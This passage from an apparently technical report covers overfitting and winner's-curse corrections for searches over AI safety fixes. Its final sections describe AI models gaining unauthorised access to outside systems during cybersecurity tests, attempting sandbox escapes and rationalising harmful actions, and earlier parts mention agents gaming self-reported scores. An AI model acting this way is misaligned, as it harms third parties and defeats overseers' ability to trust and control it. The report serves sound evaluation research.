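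Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. They copied the scoring rule of the machine learning contest website Kaggle, which reported scores to five decimal places. The final list did far better than chance on the 4,000 public labels but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

Even an honest analyst can inflate a score by reusing the test set. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out examples because the analyst had also used those examples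 to choose the attributes. Since the labels were random, no classifier could truly beat 50%.

A safety search could go wrong in a similar way if an agent keeps every small change that slightly raised the score and combines them into one recipe.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which limits how much each answer reveals. It requires two sets of items from the same population: a training set that the analyst can use freely, and a holdout that only the algorithm can read. For each candidate, the algorithm does the following:

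1. Compute the candidate's average score on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, return the training score.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with noise added, reduce a budget by one, and redraw the noise in the threshold.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points and a candidate scores 90% on the training set. If it scores 88% on the holdout, the analyst sees 90% and learns only that the holdout score is probably close. If it scores 80% on the holdout, the analyst sees something near 80% and uses up one unit of the budget.

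The noise provides differential privacy, which guarantees that replacing any one item would barely change the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about individual items and can't fit a candidate to them.

With high probability, every answer Thresholdout gives is within a chosen margin of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of candidates caught overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

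This works only if the team draws the items independently from one population and lets nobody read the holdout except through the algorithm. The team must also accept answers that are off by up to about the threshold. In a safety search, the team would have to give the agents a set of items like the hidden ones, and the agents could then train on that set.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy doesn't require a visible set. The Ladder gives a new score only when a candidate clearly beats the best so far:

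1. Score the candidate on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, publish its score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

If the step is 2 points and the best score so far is 70%, a candidate that scores 71% or 40% gets the reply "70%". A candidate that scores 73.5% gets "74%", which becomes the score to beat.

This works because it leaves few possible histories of feedback. If the step is 5 points, the best score can rise only about 20 times, and the search gets feedback only on when those rises happened and what the new scores were. Once we fix any random choices the search makes, each possible history leads to one next candidate. The candidates it could submit therefore form a finite list that doesn't depend on the test items, so ordinary statistical methods apply.

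With n test items and k candidates, the published best score has an error of at most about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error much below √(log k / n), even when the candidates are fixed in advance.

Choosing the step size is awkward, so the paper offers a version that sets it automatically. This version publishes a new score only if the candidate beats the previous best by more than one standard error of their item-by-item difference. Under the random-guessing attack, its reported score was off by no more than chance would explain. Applying it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality hardly changed the rankings.

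The drawback is that when a candidate falls short, an agent can't tell whether it came close or failed badly. This might matter if a candidate that came close contains a good idea.

The Ladder can also fail on small tests. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated 120 cases with 1,000 measurements unrelated to the outcome, and used about 40 of the cases for the public score. In each round, their attacker tried adding the remaining measurements one at a time and kept the last one that improved the published score. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the published error was about 0.4, when an accurate figure would have been about 1. They suggest publishing an average over random resamplings of the hidden items to make small gains harder to spot.

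Several participants can also defeat the Ladder by pooling what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Agents that share a leaderboard, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, should therefore share one Ladder.

### How many items the guarantees require

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reduces the Ladder's reply to a single bit, which indicates whether the candidate beat the best so far. If the search must also stop after a fixed number of improvements, far fewer histories are possible.

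The table applies the published bounds to 150 candidates. It shows how many items are enough to guarantee an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

| How the search gets feedback | Items that suffice | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| None, since the team fixed all the candidates in advance | 1,700 | Every score |
| One-bit Ladder, stopping after 7 improvements | 5,800 | Each new best candidate |
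| Original Ladder | 300,000 | The published best score |
| Thresholdout with a budget of 10 | 58 million | Every answer until the budget runs out |

These are worst-case figures that hold against any search strategy, and the proofs use generous constants. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 held-out examples. But a team can't claim the guarantee unless its test set has as many items as the bound requires. On a benchmark of 200 items, the one-bit bound allows an error of up to 27 points, which is too large to certify a fix.

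### New test sets for old benchmarks

Machine learning researchers had tuned their models against two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost a decade. To test how much this had distorted scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to check the labels, as the original team had done. The final test set had 10,000 new images.

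Recht and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on a new ImageNet test set and by 3 to 15 on a new CIFAR-10 set. The drops were smaller for newer models. If reuse were the cause, they should have been larger, since the designers of newer models had more earlier scores to learn from. Between AlexNet, an early neural network, and the best model tested, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet set and by 28.2 on the new one. The rankings largely held, although the model in first place dropped to third.

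"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes the lower accuracy on its new test set to small differences in how the original and new teams selected images. When the new team kept only the images with the most agreement among workers, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set. When they matched the original level of agreement more closely, average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original set. The images in both versions had correct labels and came from the same pool.

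This doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. If reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, later models would still show their full gains on the new images.

Kaggle contests avoid the problem of mismatched images because Kaggle randomly splits each hidden test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part, and their scores on the private part determine the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the two scores across 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. If contestants had overfitted, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

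In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference was within 2 points and about as likely to be positive as negative. The five contests with larger gaps had tiny test sets or a split that wasn't properly random. One had a public set of 90 examples, and another drew about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Among the top tenth of submissions to one large contest, public scores were about 1 point too high. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

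Kaggle contestants had good reason not to chase the public score, since it didn't decide the prize, but some did anyway. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a 2014 contest on Higgs boson data that adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. That team worked more like a search agent than a typical contestant does. It ranked first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the final one.

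### Why similar models overfit less

Correlated errors limit overfitting from test set reuse in the same way that they reduce the winner's curse. Suppose we compare two equally accurate models on 200 items. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 points if they disagree on half the items, but 2.7 points if they disagree on 15%.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers made highly similar predictions and showed, in theory and in experiments, that this similarity lets a test set be reused more times before models overfit to it. A new model can still be more accurate than a similar earlier one, since two models that agree on 85% of items can differ in accuracy by as much as 15 points.

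Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation, that a researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the Ladder by hand. Recht and colleagues say they found little reason in their data to prefer either explanation.

Both could apply to safety searches. Nearly all of Chen and colleagues' methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own answers, so the results were probably quite similar. But similarity only reduces the effect of luck in the choice of test items. If all the methods exploit the same quirk of a benchmark, all their scores will be too high.

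### When nobody sees the losing candidates

Roelofs and colleagues could examine every submission, including the failures, but readers of a public leaderboard often can't. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) audited Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. It reports that some developers could test many private variants at once without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the leaderboard for models that read images.

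This is mainly the winner's curse with the number of attempts hidden, rather than the reuse of a fixed test set, because Chatbot Arena users keep asking new questions. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score about two standard errors too high. Votes cast after release would correct this error if the final rating used only those votes. But if they came from the same kind of users, they would not show that a variant suits those users' tastes in particular.

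The paper's simulations suggest that testing variants in parallel could explain how quickly the top-ranked model changed. On 4 March 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached first place. The simulations make this explanation plausible but don't establish that it is what happened.

A safety team that publishes its winning fix without saying how many it tried leaves readers with the same problem.

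### What happened when agents ran the search

Bertran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on agents. They had Claude Opus agents develop models for eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and predicting which chat replies people prefer. Each agent could try up to several hundred versions and saw each version's score on a hidden validation set. The researchers also kept a separate holdout set and never showed the agents their scores on it.

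Scores on the two sets stayed close throughout on all eight tasks. In separate runs with the one-bit Ladder, the agents did as well or slightly better on the holdout. So they seem to have made little use of the exact scores, perhaps because the changes that mattered had large effects.

The researchers also tested whether the winning methods could be described in a few words, which would leave little room for facts about individual test items. They summarised each improvement in at most 32 tokens, or about two dozen words, and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but not the validation set. It came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

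This is good evidence but not a guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token summary still allows an error of 20 points on 5,000 items. The bound also covers only the copy built from the summary, not the original model.

The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents working from short summaries reproduced none of these 38 inflated results, but they reproduced 58 of the other 64. The experiment changed the instructions and the access together, and made some of the validation sets smaller or noisier, so it can't show whether the instructions alone would have caused overfitting.

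Other agents show a larger gap. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on MLE-bench, a benchmark of past Kaggle contests, in which choosing each agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes this partly to reusing the validation set and partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores. But choosing entries this way also selects for luck on the test, so the figure overstates how much a better validation set would help.

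### What carries over to safety searches

The reassuring studies used much larger tests than most safety searches do. In their main experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave their agents validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, while the Kaggle contests with the worst gaps often had only a few hundred. A safety benchmark of 200 items is closer in size to those contests, so the reassuring studies don't show that agents can safely see hundreds of scores on it.

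The effect also depends on the kind of access agents have. Wen and colleagues' agents could submit unlimited predictions, which the random-guessing attack requires. Chen and colleagues' agents submitted training methods instead and couldn't choose a model's answers one by one. This makes the theoretical worst case much less likely, though the agents could still adapt to the benchmarks more slowly.

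The ImageNet result applies more directly. The old test set was still useful for choosing between models, because their rankings largely held on the new images. But someone who needed a model to be right 80% of the time would have approved one that scored 83% on the old images and only 72% on the new ones. A developer certifying a safety fix also needs to know whether it meets a required level, and new conversations with users will probably differ from a benchmark more than one set of photographs differs from another.

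One-bit feedback seems worth trying in safety searches, since Bertran's agents did no worse with it. The standard Ladder bounds apply to averages over items, so they don't directly cover the geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used. Dwork and colleagues describe a related method, SparseValidate, for answering any yes/no question about the hidden data, such as whether a candidate clears every gate and beats the best score by 3 points. It stops after a set number of yes answers.

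Suppose a team allows at most 150 questions about whether a fix passes the test, and at most two yes answers. Suppose also that any useless fix chosen in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of a yes. At most 11,326 sequences of answers are possible before the last question, so even if an agent uses all the earlier answers to choose the last fix, the chance of a false yes on that question is at most about 1.1%. To get the one-in-a-million chance for fixes chosen in advance, the team would need a very strict pass mark or a very large test.

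## Estimating the true performance of a selected winner

The Ladder and Thresholdout limit the information available to a search while it is running. A team that has finished its search can instead correct the winner's score. Several methods do this, and they can give quite different answers for the same data, partly because they estimate different quantities.

### SIREN's target

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a method built for searches over language model prompts and programs. In these searches, software called a tuner tries many ways of instructing the same model and returns the one that did best.

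We could ask how good the returned prompt is. Or we could ask how well we would do on average if we ran the tuner again with the same budget and used whatever it returned. SIREN's designers care about the average result of the whole procedure:

θ(B) = expected score, on a new item, of the prompt that a tuner with budget B returns.

The average is over the data the tuner happens to see, its random choices and the new item. For a safety team, θ(B) would be the average result of trying 150 fixes and releasing the winner. That number helps a developer decide whether such searches are worth running, but to certify a fix, the developer needs to know how that particular fix performs.

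SIREN itself estimates something narrower than θ(B), because it takes one finished search as given. It works like this:

1. Freeze a shortlist of K candidates from the search.
2. Collect evaluation items that the search never used.
3. Split these items at random into two halves. Score every candidate on one half and turn the scores into weights, with higher scores getting more weight.
4. Score every candidate on the other half and take the weighted average.
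5. Repeat with new random splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.

The weights and the scores come from different items, so a candidate that was lucky in one half gets no benefit from that luck in the other.

The weight for candidate k is exp(s_k/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all candidates, where s_k is its score between 0 and 1. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the leader. The main experiments use τ = 1, which barely favours it. With ten candidates scoring between 44% and 62%, the best gets a weight of 10.9% and the worst 9.1%. The result is close to a plain average of the shortlist, so it is not very informative about the winner. A smaller τ would concentrate the weights, but SIREN would still model a team that picks its fix partly at random.

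A hard choice of the top scorer makes the margin of error difficult to calculate, because changing a few items can switch the winner when two candidates nearly tie. Zhang and colleagues use soft weights for this reason. In their simulations, 95% intervals based on a hard choice contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for intervals based on soft weights.

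### The item-level bootstrap

To get a margin of error, SIREN calculates how much each evaluation item contributed to the estimate. An item contributes directly when it falls in the half that supplies the scores, and indirectly when it falls in the half that sets the weights. SIREN adds up both effects over all the splits to get one number per item, ψ_i.

It then multiplies each item's deviation from the average contribution by a random draw from a standard normal distribution and adds up the results:

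G = (1/√M) × Σ ζ_i (ψ_i − average ψ),

where M is the number of items and ζ_i is the random draw for item i. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with a different set of items. All candidates share the same draw for a given item, which preserves the correlation between their scores. Nobody has to rerun the tuner, and in one test the calculation was about 38 times faster than redoing all the splits on resampled items.

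In simulations with 100 to 2,000 items and two to ten candidates, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93.9% to 95.9% of the time. Another simulation compared two equally good systems, one selected from 3 identical candidates and the other from 50. On 500 items, the best of 3 scored 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 50 scored 4.0 points too high. The system with 50 candidates scored higher in 94% of comparisons. SIREN's estimates stayed within 0.4 points of the truth.

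### A deployment decision that changed

Zhang and colleagues also tried SIREN on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, with eleven open models, two tuners and four search budgets. In the four combinations of subject and tuner, the winner's own score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, and SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it.

In one case, this would have changed what the team deployed. The model Yi-1.5 answered 19.6% of the maths questions correctly with its default prompt. After a search using 1.5 million tokens, the best prompt scored 21.4%, which suggests switching prompts. SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, which suggests keeping the default.

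However, the reference value describes SIREN's own soft-weighted rule, so SIREN was almost bound to come closer to it. When the researchers compared each estimate with its own rule's performance on fresh data, the average errors were 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the gap of 1.0 to 3.1 points must therefore come from the difference between the best prompt and a near-average of the shortlist, and little of it from luck.

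For Yi-1.5, the tuner had kept six prompts, and the evaluation used 1,251 questions. If all six prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about 1.4 points too high. Subtracting that from the winning score leaves 20.0%, still slightly above the default. A team planning to deploy the winning prompt would have had no good reason to reject it, but only weak evidence for it.

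### Ten fixes and four corrections

Other methods aim directly at the winner. To compare them, suppose a team tests ten fixes for deception on the same 200 items, and the model gives honest answers at these rates:

62%, 59%, 57%, 55%, 54%, 52%, 51%, 49%, 47%, 44%.

The untrained model's true rate is 50%, and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. For now, we assume that the errors are independent and that the team chose all ten fixes in advance. Is the winner really better than the untrained model?

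| Method | Best estimate | 95% interval | Width in points | What the team must log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.0% | 55.1% to 68.9% | 13.7 | The winner's score |
| Bonferroni | 62.0% | 52.2% to 71.8% | 19.6 | The winner's score and the number of fixes tried |
| Shrinkage | 58.4% | 53.1% to 63.7% | 10.6 | Every fix's score |
| Conditional | 60.5% | 46.2% to 68.7% | 22.5 | Every fix's score and how their errors correlate |
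| Hybrid | 60.5% | 50.2% to 68.9% | 18.7 | Every fix's score and how their errors correlate |

The uncorrected 95% interval around the winner's measured score is too narrow. If ten fixes are equally good, it contains the winner's true score only 78% of the time. With 150 equally good fixes, that falls to 2%.

**Bonferroni** intervals solve this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the ten fixes, which widens each interval from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors on either side. There is then at least a 95% chance that every interval contains its fix's true score, so the winner's interval has at least that chance too, whichever fix wins. Bonferroni doesn't lower the winner's score, however, so the team's estimate is still too high.

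**Shrinkage** pulls the winner's score towards the average of 53%, using the ratio of true variance to total variance, which is 0.60 here. This gives the narrowest interval, but only by treating the ratio as known. Ten scores are too few to estimate it precisely, and values from about 0.16 to 0.88 are compatible with the data. Across that range, the winner's estimated score varies from 54% to 61%, before allowing for any other error. Shrinkage also assumes that the true scores are roughly normally distributed. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021), in *Inference on Winners*, found that shrinkage of this kind reduced the winner's curse in estimates of economic mobility for American neighbourhoods but did not eliminate it.

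Andrews and colleagues propose the **conditional** interval, which asks what the winner's score tells us given that it won. The runner-up scored 59%, so the winner's score must have been above 59%, or we would be looking at a different fix. If its true score is μ, the chance that it would measure above 62% given that it measured above 59% is

Φ((μ − 62)/3.5) / Φ((μ − 59)/3.5).

The lower end of the interval is the μ that makes this chance 2.5%, and the upper end is the μ that makes it 97.5%. The μ that makes it 50% is the best estimate, in the sense that it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

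This interval has a stronger guarantee than Bonferroni's. Among all the searches that a particular fix wins, it contains that fix's true score 95% of the time, whereas Bonferroni guarantees this only on average over all winners. However, the interval is very wide when the top two scores are close. If the runner-up had scored 61%, the lower end would have dropped from 46% to 17%, because even a very poor fix that happened to score above 61% would probably score only just above it.

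The **hybrid** interval avoids this problem. It starts with an interval for each of the ten fixes, wide enough that all ten contain their true scores at once 99.5% of the time. The winner's runs from 49.8% to 74.2%. The method then does the conditional calculation assuming the winner's true score lies in that range, with a small adjustment for the 0.5% chance that it doesn't. With a runner-up at 61%, the lower end of the hybrid interval would fall only to 49.9%. Like Bonferroni, the hybrid interval is valid on average over winners but not for each possible winner separately.

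The Bonferroni, shrinkage and hybrid intervals all support the conclusion that the winner beats the untrained model, though the hybrid only barely does. The conditional interval leaves the question open. The team should choose its method before it sees the scores, or it will be tempted to pick the one that lets the fix pass. I would use the hybrid or Bonferroni here, because the team cares about how often its procedure approves bad fixes, and because the shrinkage interval depends heavily on a ratio that the team can't measure from ten scores.

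The results also depend on the errors being independent, which they usually aren't when all the fixes are tested on the same items. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a 3-point lead would be less likely to occur by luck, and the lower end of the conditional interval would rise from 46.2% to 52.9%. A team can estimate the correlation only if it has recorded which items each fix passed.

### What the corrections did on real data

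Andrews and colleagues applied their methods to an experiment on charitable giving, in which 50,083 people received one of 37 versions of a fundraising letter. The best version raised $1.52 per person and the next best $1.51.

| Method | 95% interval for the best letter |
|---|---|
| No correction | $0.83 to $2.20 |
| Simultaneous interval for all letters | $0.40 to $2.63 |
| Conditional | −$47.66 to $1.42 |
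| Hybrid | $0.19 to $1.47 |

The simultaneous interval works like Bonferroni but accounts for correlations. The top letters performed similarly, which made the lower end of the conditional interval useless, but the researchers could cut it off at zero because a letter can't raise a negative amount.

They also simulated the experiment 10,000 times, treating the original results as the truth. The uncorrected estimate for the winning letter was typically $0.61 too high, and the hybrid estimate was $0.18 too low. Ignoring direction, the typical error was $0.61 without correction and $0.64 with the hybrid. The correction mostly removed the upward bias but didn't bring the estimate closer to the truth. It is still useful for a safety fix, because overestimating the fix's effect is more dangerous than underestimating it.

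The hybrid estimate remained slightly off because each letter except the control brought in only about 20 donations, too few for the normal distribution to be a good approximation. Safety tests have the same problem when failures are rare. If a fix cuts deception to 2%, a test with 200 items will produce about four failures, too few for the formulas above to be reliable.

### Lists of promising fixes

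A team that wants to keep several fixes for further work can use false discovery rate control, which limits the expected share of useless fixes among those it keeps.

The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts with a p-value for each fix, which is the probability that a useless fix would score at least as high. It ranks the fixes from smallest p-value to largest. With ten fixes and a permitted false discovery rate of 10%, it compares the smallest p-value with 1%, the next with 2%, and so on up to 10%. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and keeps that fix and all those ranked before it.

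In the example, the method keeps the fixes that scored 62%, 59% and 57%. Under Bonferroni, which is stricter, only the top fix has an interval entirely above 50%. If the next step is a better test of each fix on the list, the longer list is more useful, because including a useless fix wastes one test, while leaving out a good one might mean never finding it.

Under false discovery rate control, whether a fix makes the list depends partly on how the other fixes scored. The fix that scored 55% has a p-value of 7.7% and misses the list, but it would have made the list if the other nine had all scored 65%, because the limit for tenth place is 10%. The method allows more doubtful fixes when there are more good ones to balance them, which makes sense for a list but not for certifying the one fix that a developer releases. Making the list also shows only that a fix probably has some effect, while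 a safety requirement usually calls for an effect of a certain size.

### Splitting the data

A simpler way to get an unbiased score is to choose the winner on half the items and measure it on the other half. In the example, the winner's score would then have a standard error of 5 points and an interval of 9.8 points on either side, the same width as the Bonferroni interval for ten fixes. With 150 fixes, the Bonferroni interval would widen to 12.6 points on either side, while the interval from splitting would stay at 9.8. But the team would be choosing its winner on only 100 items, so it would be more likely to choose a worse one.

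Cross-validation uses the data more fully by repeating the process so that every part is used for testing in turn. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) used it to compare rules for choosing winners at Netflix. The company runs thousands of randomised experiments a year on its users, each comparing several versions of a feature. One rule might be to launch the version with the largest statistically significant gain in viewing.

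The researchers took 123 past experiments and divided the users in each one into groups. They used a rule to choose a version based on all the groups except one, measured that version on the remaining group, and repeated this for every group. The resulting estimate is slightly too low, because the choice is based on less data than it would be in practice. To check this, they used more, smaller groups, and the estimates hardly changed.

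Judging each winner on the data that selected it gave estimates that were consistently too high. It also made one new rule look far better than another, although cross-validation showed them to be about equal. Chou and colleagues point out that adding more experiments would not have helped, because the bias depends on the number of users in each experiment.

Netflix adopted a new rule after cross-validation estimated a 33% gain over the old one, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. This estimate is probably slightly inflated by the winner's curse too, because the researchers also tried other rules that they don't report.

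An AI developer could test its selection rules the same way, using records from many past searches to check whether taking the top scorer gives safer models than, say, taking the most cautious of the top five. But cross-validation measures how well a rule does on average, so a good result would not show that any particular winner works.

### When each agent measures itself differently

All these corrections assume that each candidate's score is right on average. This is often untrue on MLE-bench, the benchmark of past Kaggle contests, because an agent usually has to set aside its own validation data and report its own score. *AIRA_2* cites self-reporting as one cause of the gap of 9 to 13 points in medals between choosing entries by validation score and by test score. It also warns that a bug in an agent's code can inflate its validation score.

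If nine agents measure themselves correctly and one accidentally trains on its validation data, that one will probably report the highest score. Shrinkage would remove only part of its false lead, and a Bonferroni-corrected interval would still be centered on the inflated score.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) measured the gap between the entries that agents chose by validation score and the best entries they had produced. The gap was a particular problem when attempts shared little information. Strict validation instructions slightly improved the chosen entries but made the best available entries worse. The paper suggests, but did not test, that the gap may grow with the number of different validation methods used, regardless of the number of entries.

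If that is right, the most useful precaution is to score every candidate in the same way. Chen and colleagues did this by having a separate evaluator do the scoring, so their search scores are much better suited to these corrections.

### What a correction cannot repair

SIREN's guarantee applies only to a fixed shortlist and to items not used in the search. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended adaptive search for future work. The other corrections in the example similarly rely on the team having fixed its ten candidates in advance. If an agent had designed the tenth candidate after seeing how the first nine did on the same items, counting ten candidates would understate the amount of selection.

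Missing records cause a similar error. Suppose the team had tried 150 fixes but logged only the best ten. The correct Bonferroni interval for the winner would run from 49.4% to 74.6%, so the team could no longer say that the fix beats the untrained model. Re-runs with a new random seed and abandoned versions that someone scored and deleted also count as attempts, and no formula can recover unlogged attempts afterwards.

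A correction also cannot show that a fix works only on the benchmark used to choose it. Chen and colleagues' prompt-injection winner closed 70.9% of the headroom on the one benchmark its agents had worked on. If that benchmark had 200 items and an untrained score of 50%, a Bonferroni interval for 150 candidates would put the share of headroom closed between about 46% and 96%. That interval would be a good estimate of how the fix performs on more items of the same kind, but on another prompt-injection benchmark the same fix closed −11.9% of the headroom.

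### Use on safety fixes

None of these papers applies its method to a safety countermeasure. SIREN's experiments cover exam questions and short programs, and the examples for the other methods come from charity, housing and television. Chen and colleagues acknowledged the winner's curse in their safety searches but published the winning scores uncorrected.

The conditional and hybrid formulas could be badly wrong for those scores, because the geometric mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, and near that point its errors are far from normally distributed. It would be easier to correct the score on each benchmark separately, with a Bonferroni adjustment for both the number of benchmarks and the number of fixes.

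The methods of Andrews and colleagues could also help estimate side effects, because they let a team select on one measurement and estimate another. A team could choose a fix for its safety score and then correct the estimate of its over-refusal rate, if it had logged how the errors in the two measurements are related. If the fix also had to pass an over-refusal gate, the correction would have to account for that selection too.

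## Audits that gave no warning of later incidents

Correcting a winning fix's score for selection gives a better estimate of how it does on one kind of test, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give a pass on that kind of test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It concluded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The incidents show that a pass can mean little when an audit leaves out the conditions that bring out a fault. They can't be used to estimate how much a search over countermeasures inflates a score, because they did not follow a documented search of that kind.

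### What the audits had missed

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a piece of secret information on a target machine. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved four different models and seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

In July, Anthropic had called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. By September it no longer took those statements at face value and instead blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it pursues a narrow task even when that could do harm. The clearest evidence came from Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying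 incident. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only 1% of the time.

Anthropic had already reported milder cases of both faults in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's tests. In one case, a model rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

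A larger audit of the usual kind would probably not have helped, because the conditions that led to the incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that might have had internet access and found six runs that made up the first three incidents, or one run in 23,500. An audit of 548 conversations drawn at random from the same mix (the number that Chen and colleagues used to score each submission in their week-long searches) would have about a 2% chance of including one such run. Yet when Anthropic later recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. At that rate, two simulated runs would have had a 97% chance of exposing the fault.

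### The tests that Anthropic added

Anthropic has since made three scenarios a standard part of its pre-release audits:

- A capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope.
- Coding and data tasks that a model can't finish without probing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in.
- A simplified version of the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

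The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Severe harm in capture-the-flag | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
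| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the first scenario, but the scores don't match the incidents very well. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, yet it did better in this scenario than the two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is wary of using these results to rank models closely.

Every model passed the third scenario. We know this scenario can detect a bad model because a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Even so, Mythos 5 passed it while failing the first scenario four times out of five, so passing one scenario is weak evidence that a model will pass a neighbouring one.

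The absolute rates also need caution. The auditor model probably raises them by actively trying to provoke harm. In every run where Mythos 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm in the first scenario, which was entirely simulated, the model had expressed a belief that at least part of the situation was fake.

### Whether newer training reduced the fault

Anthropic built 12 scenarios to measure biased reasoning and ran each one five times per model. A judge model rated the severity from 1 to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Opus 5 had averaged 4.4 early in reinforcement learning.

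Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so it probably did not pick its newer models for scoring well on it. The comparison resembles a confirmation test in that respect. However, Anthropic designed the scenarios to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other production models. If it kept the scenarios in which those models did worst, their scores would be worse than on a fresh set, and a newer model would look better even if it were no less biased. This effect, the reverse of the winner's curse, probably can't explain the whole improvement, since Opus 5 also improved a lot between its own early and late versions.

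An experiment on Mythos 5 gives stronger evidence. Anthropic went back to a version from midway through reinforcement learning and trained a second branch with more alignment environments, which are exercises that reward good conduct, such as accepting that a blocked task can't be done. The starting version averaged 5.2 for biased reasoning, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 and the new branch averaged 2.8. Because both branches began from the same model, the extra exercises are the most likely cause of the difference. But Anthropic did only one training run of each kind. The exercises also resemble the test, since both tempt a model to break a limit to finish a task, so the result is weaker evidence that the same training would prevent other kinds of faults.

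All these figures come from Anthropic's own investigation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to carry out an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

### The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released

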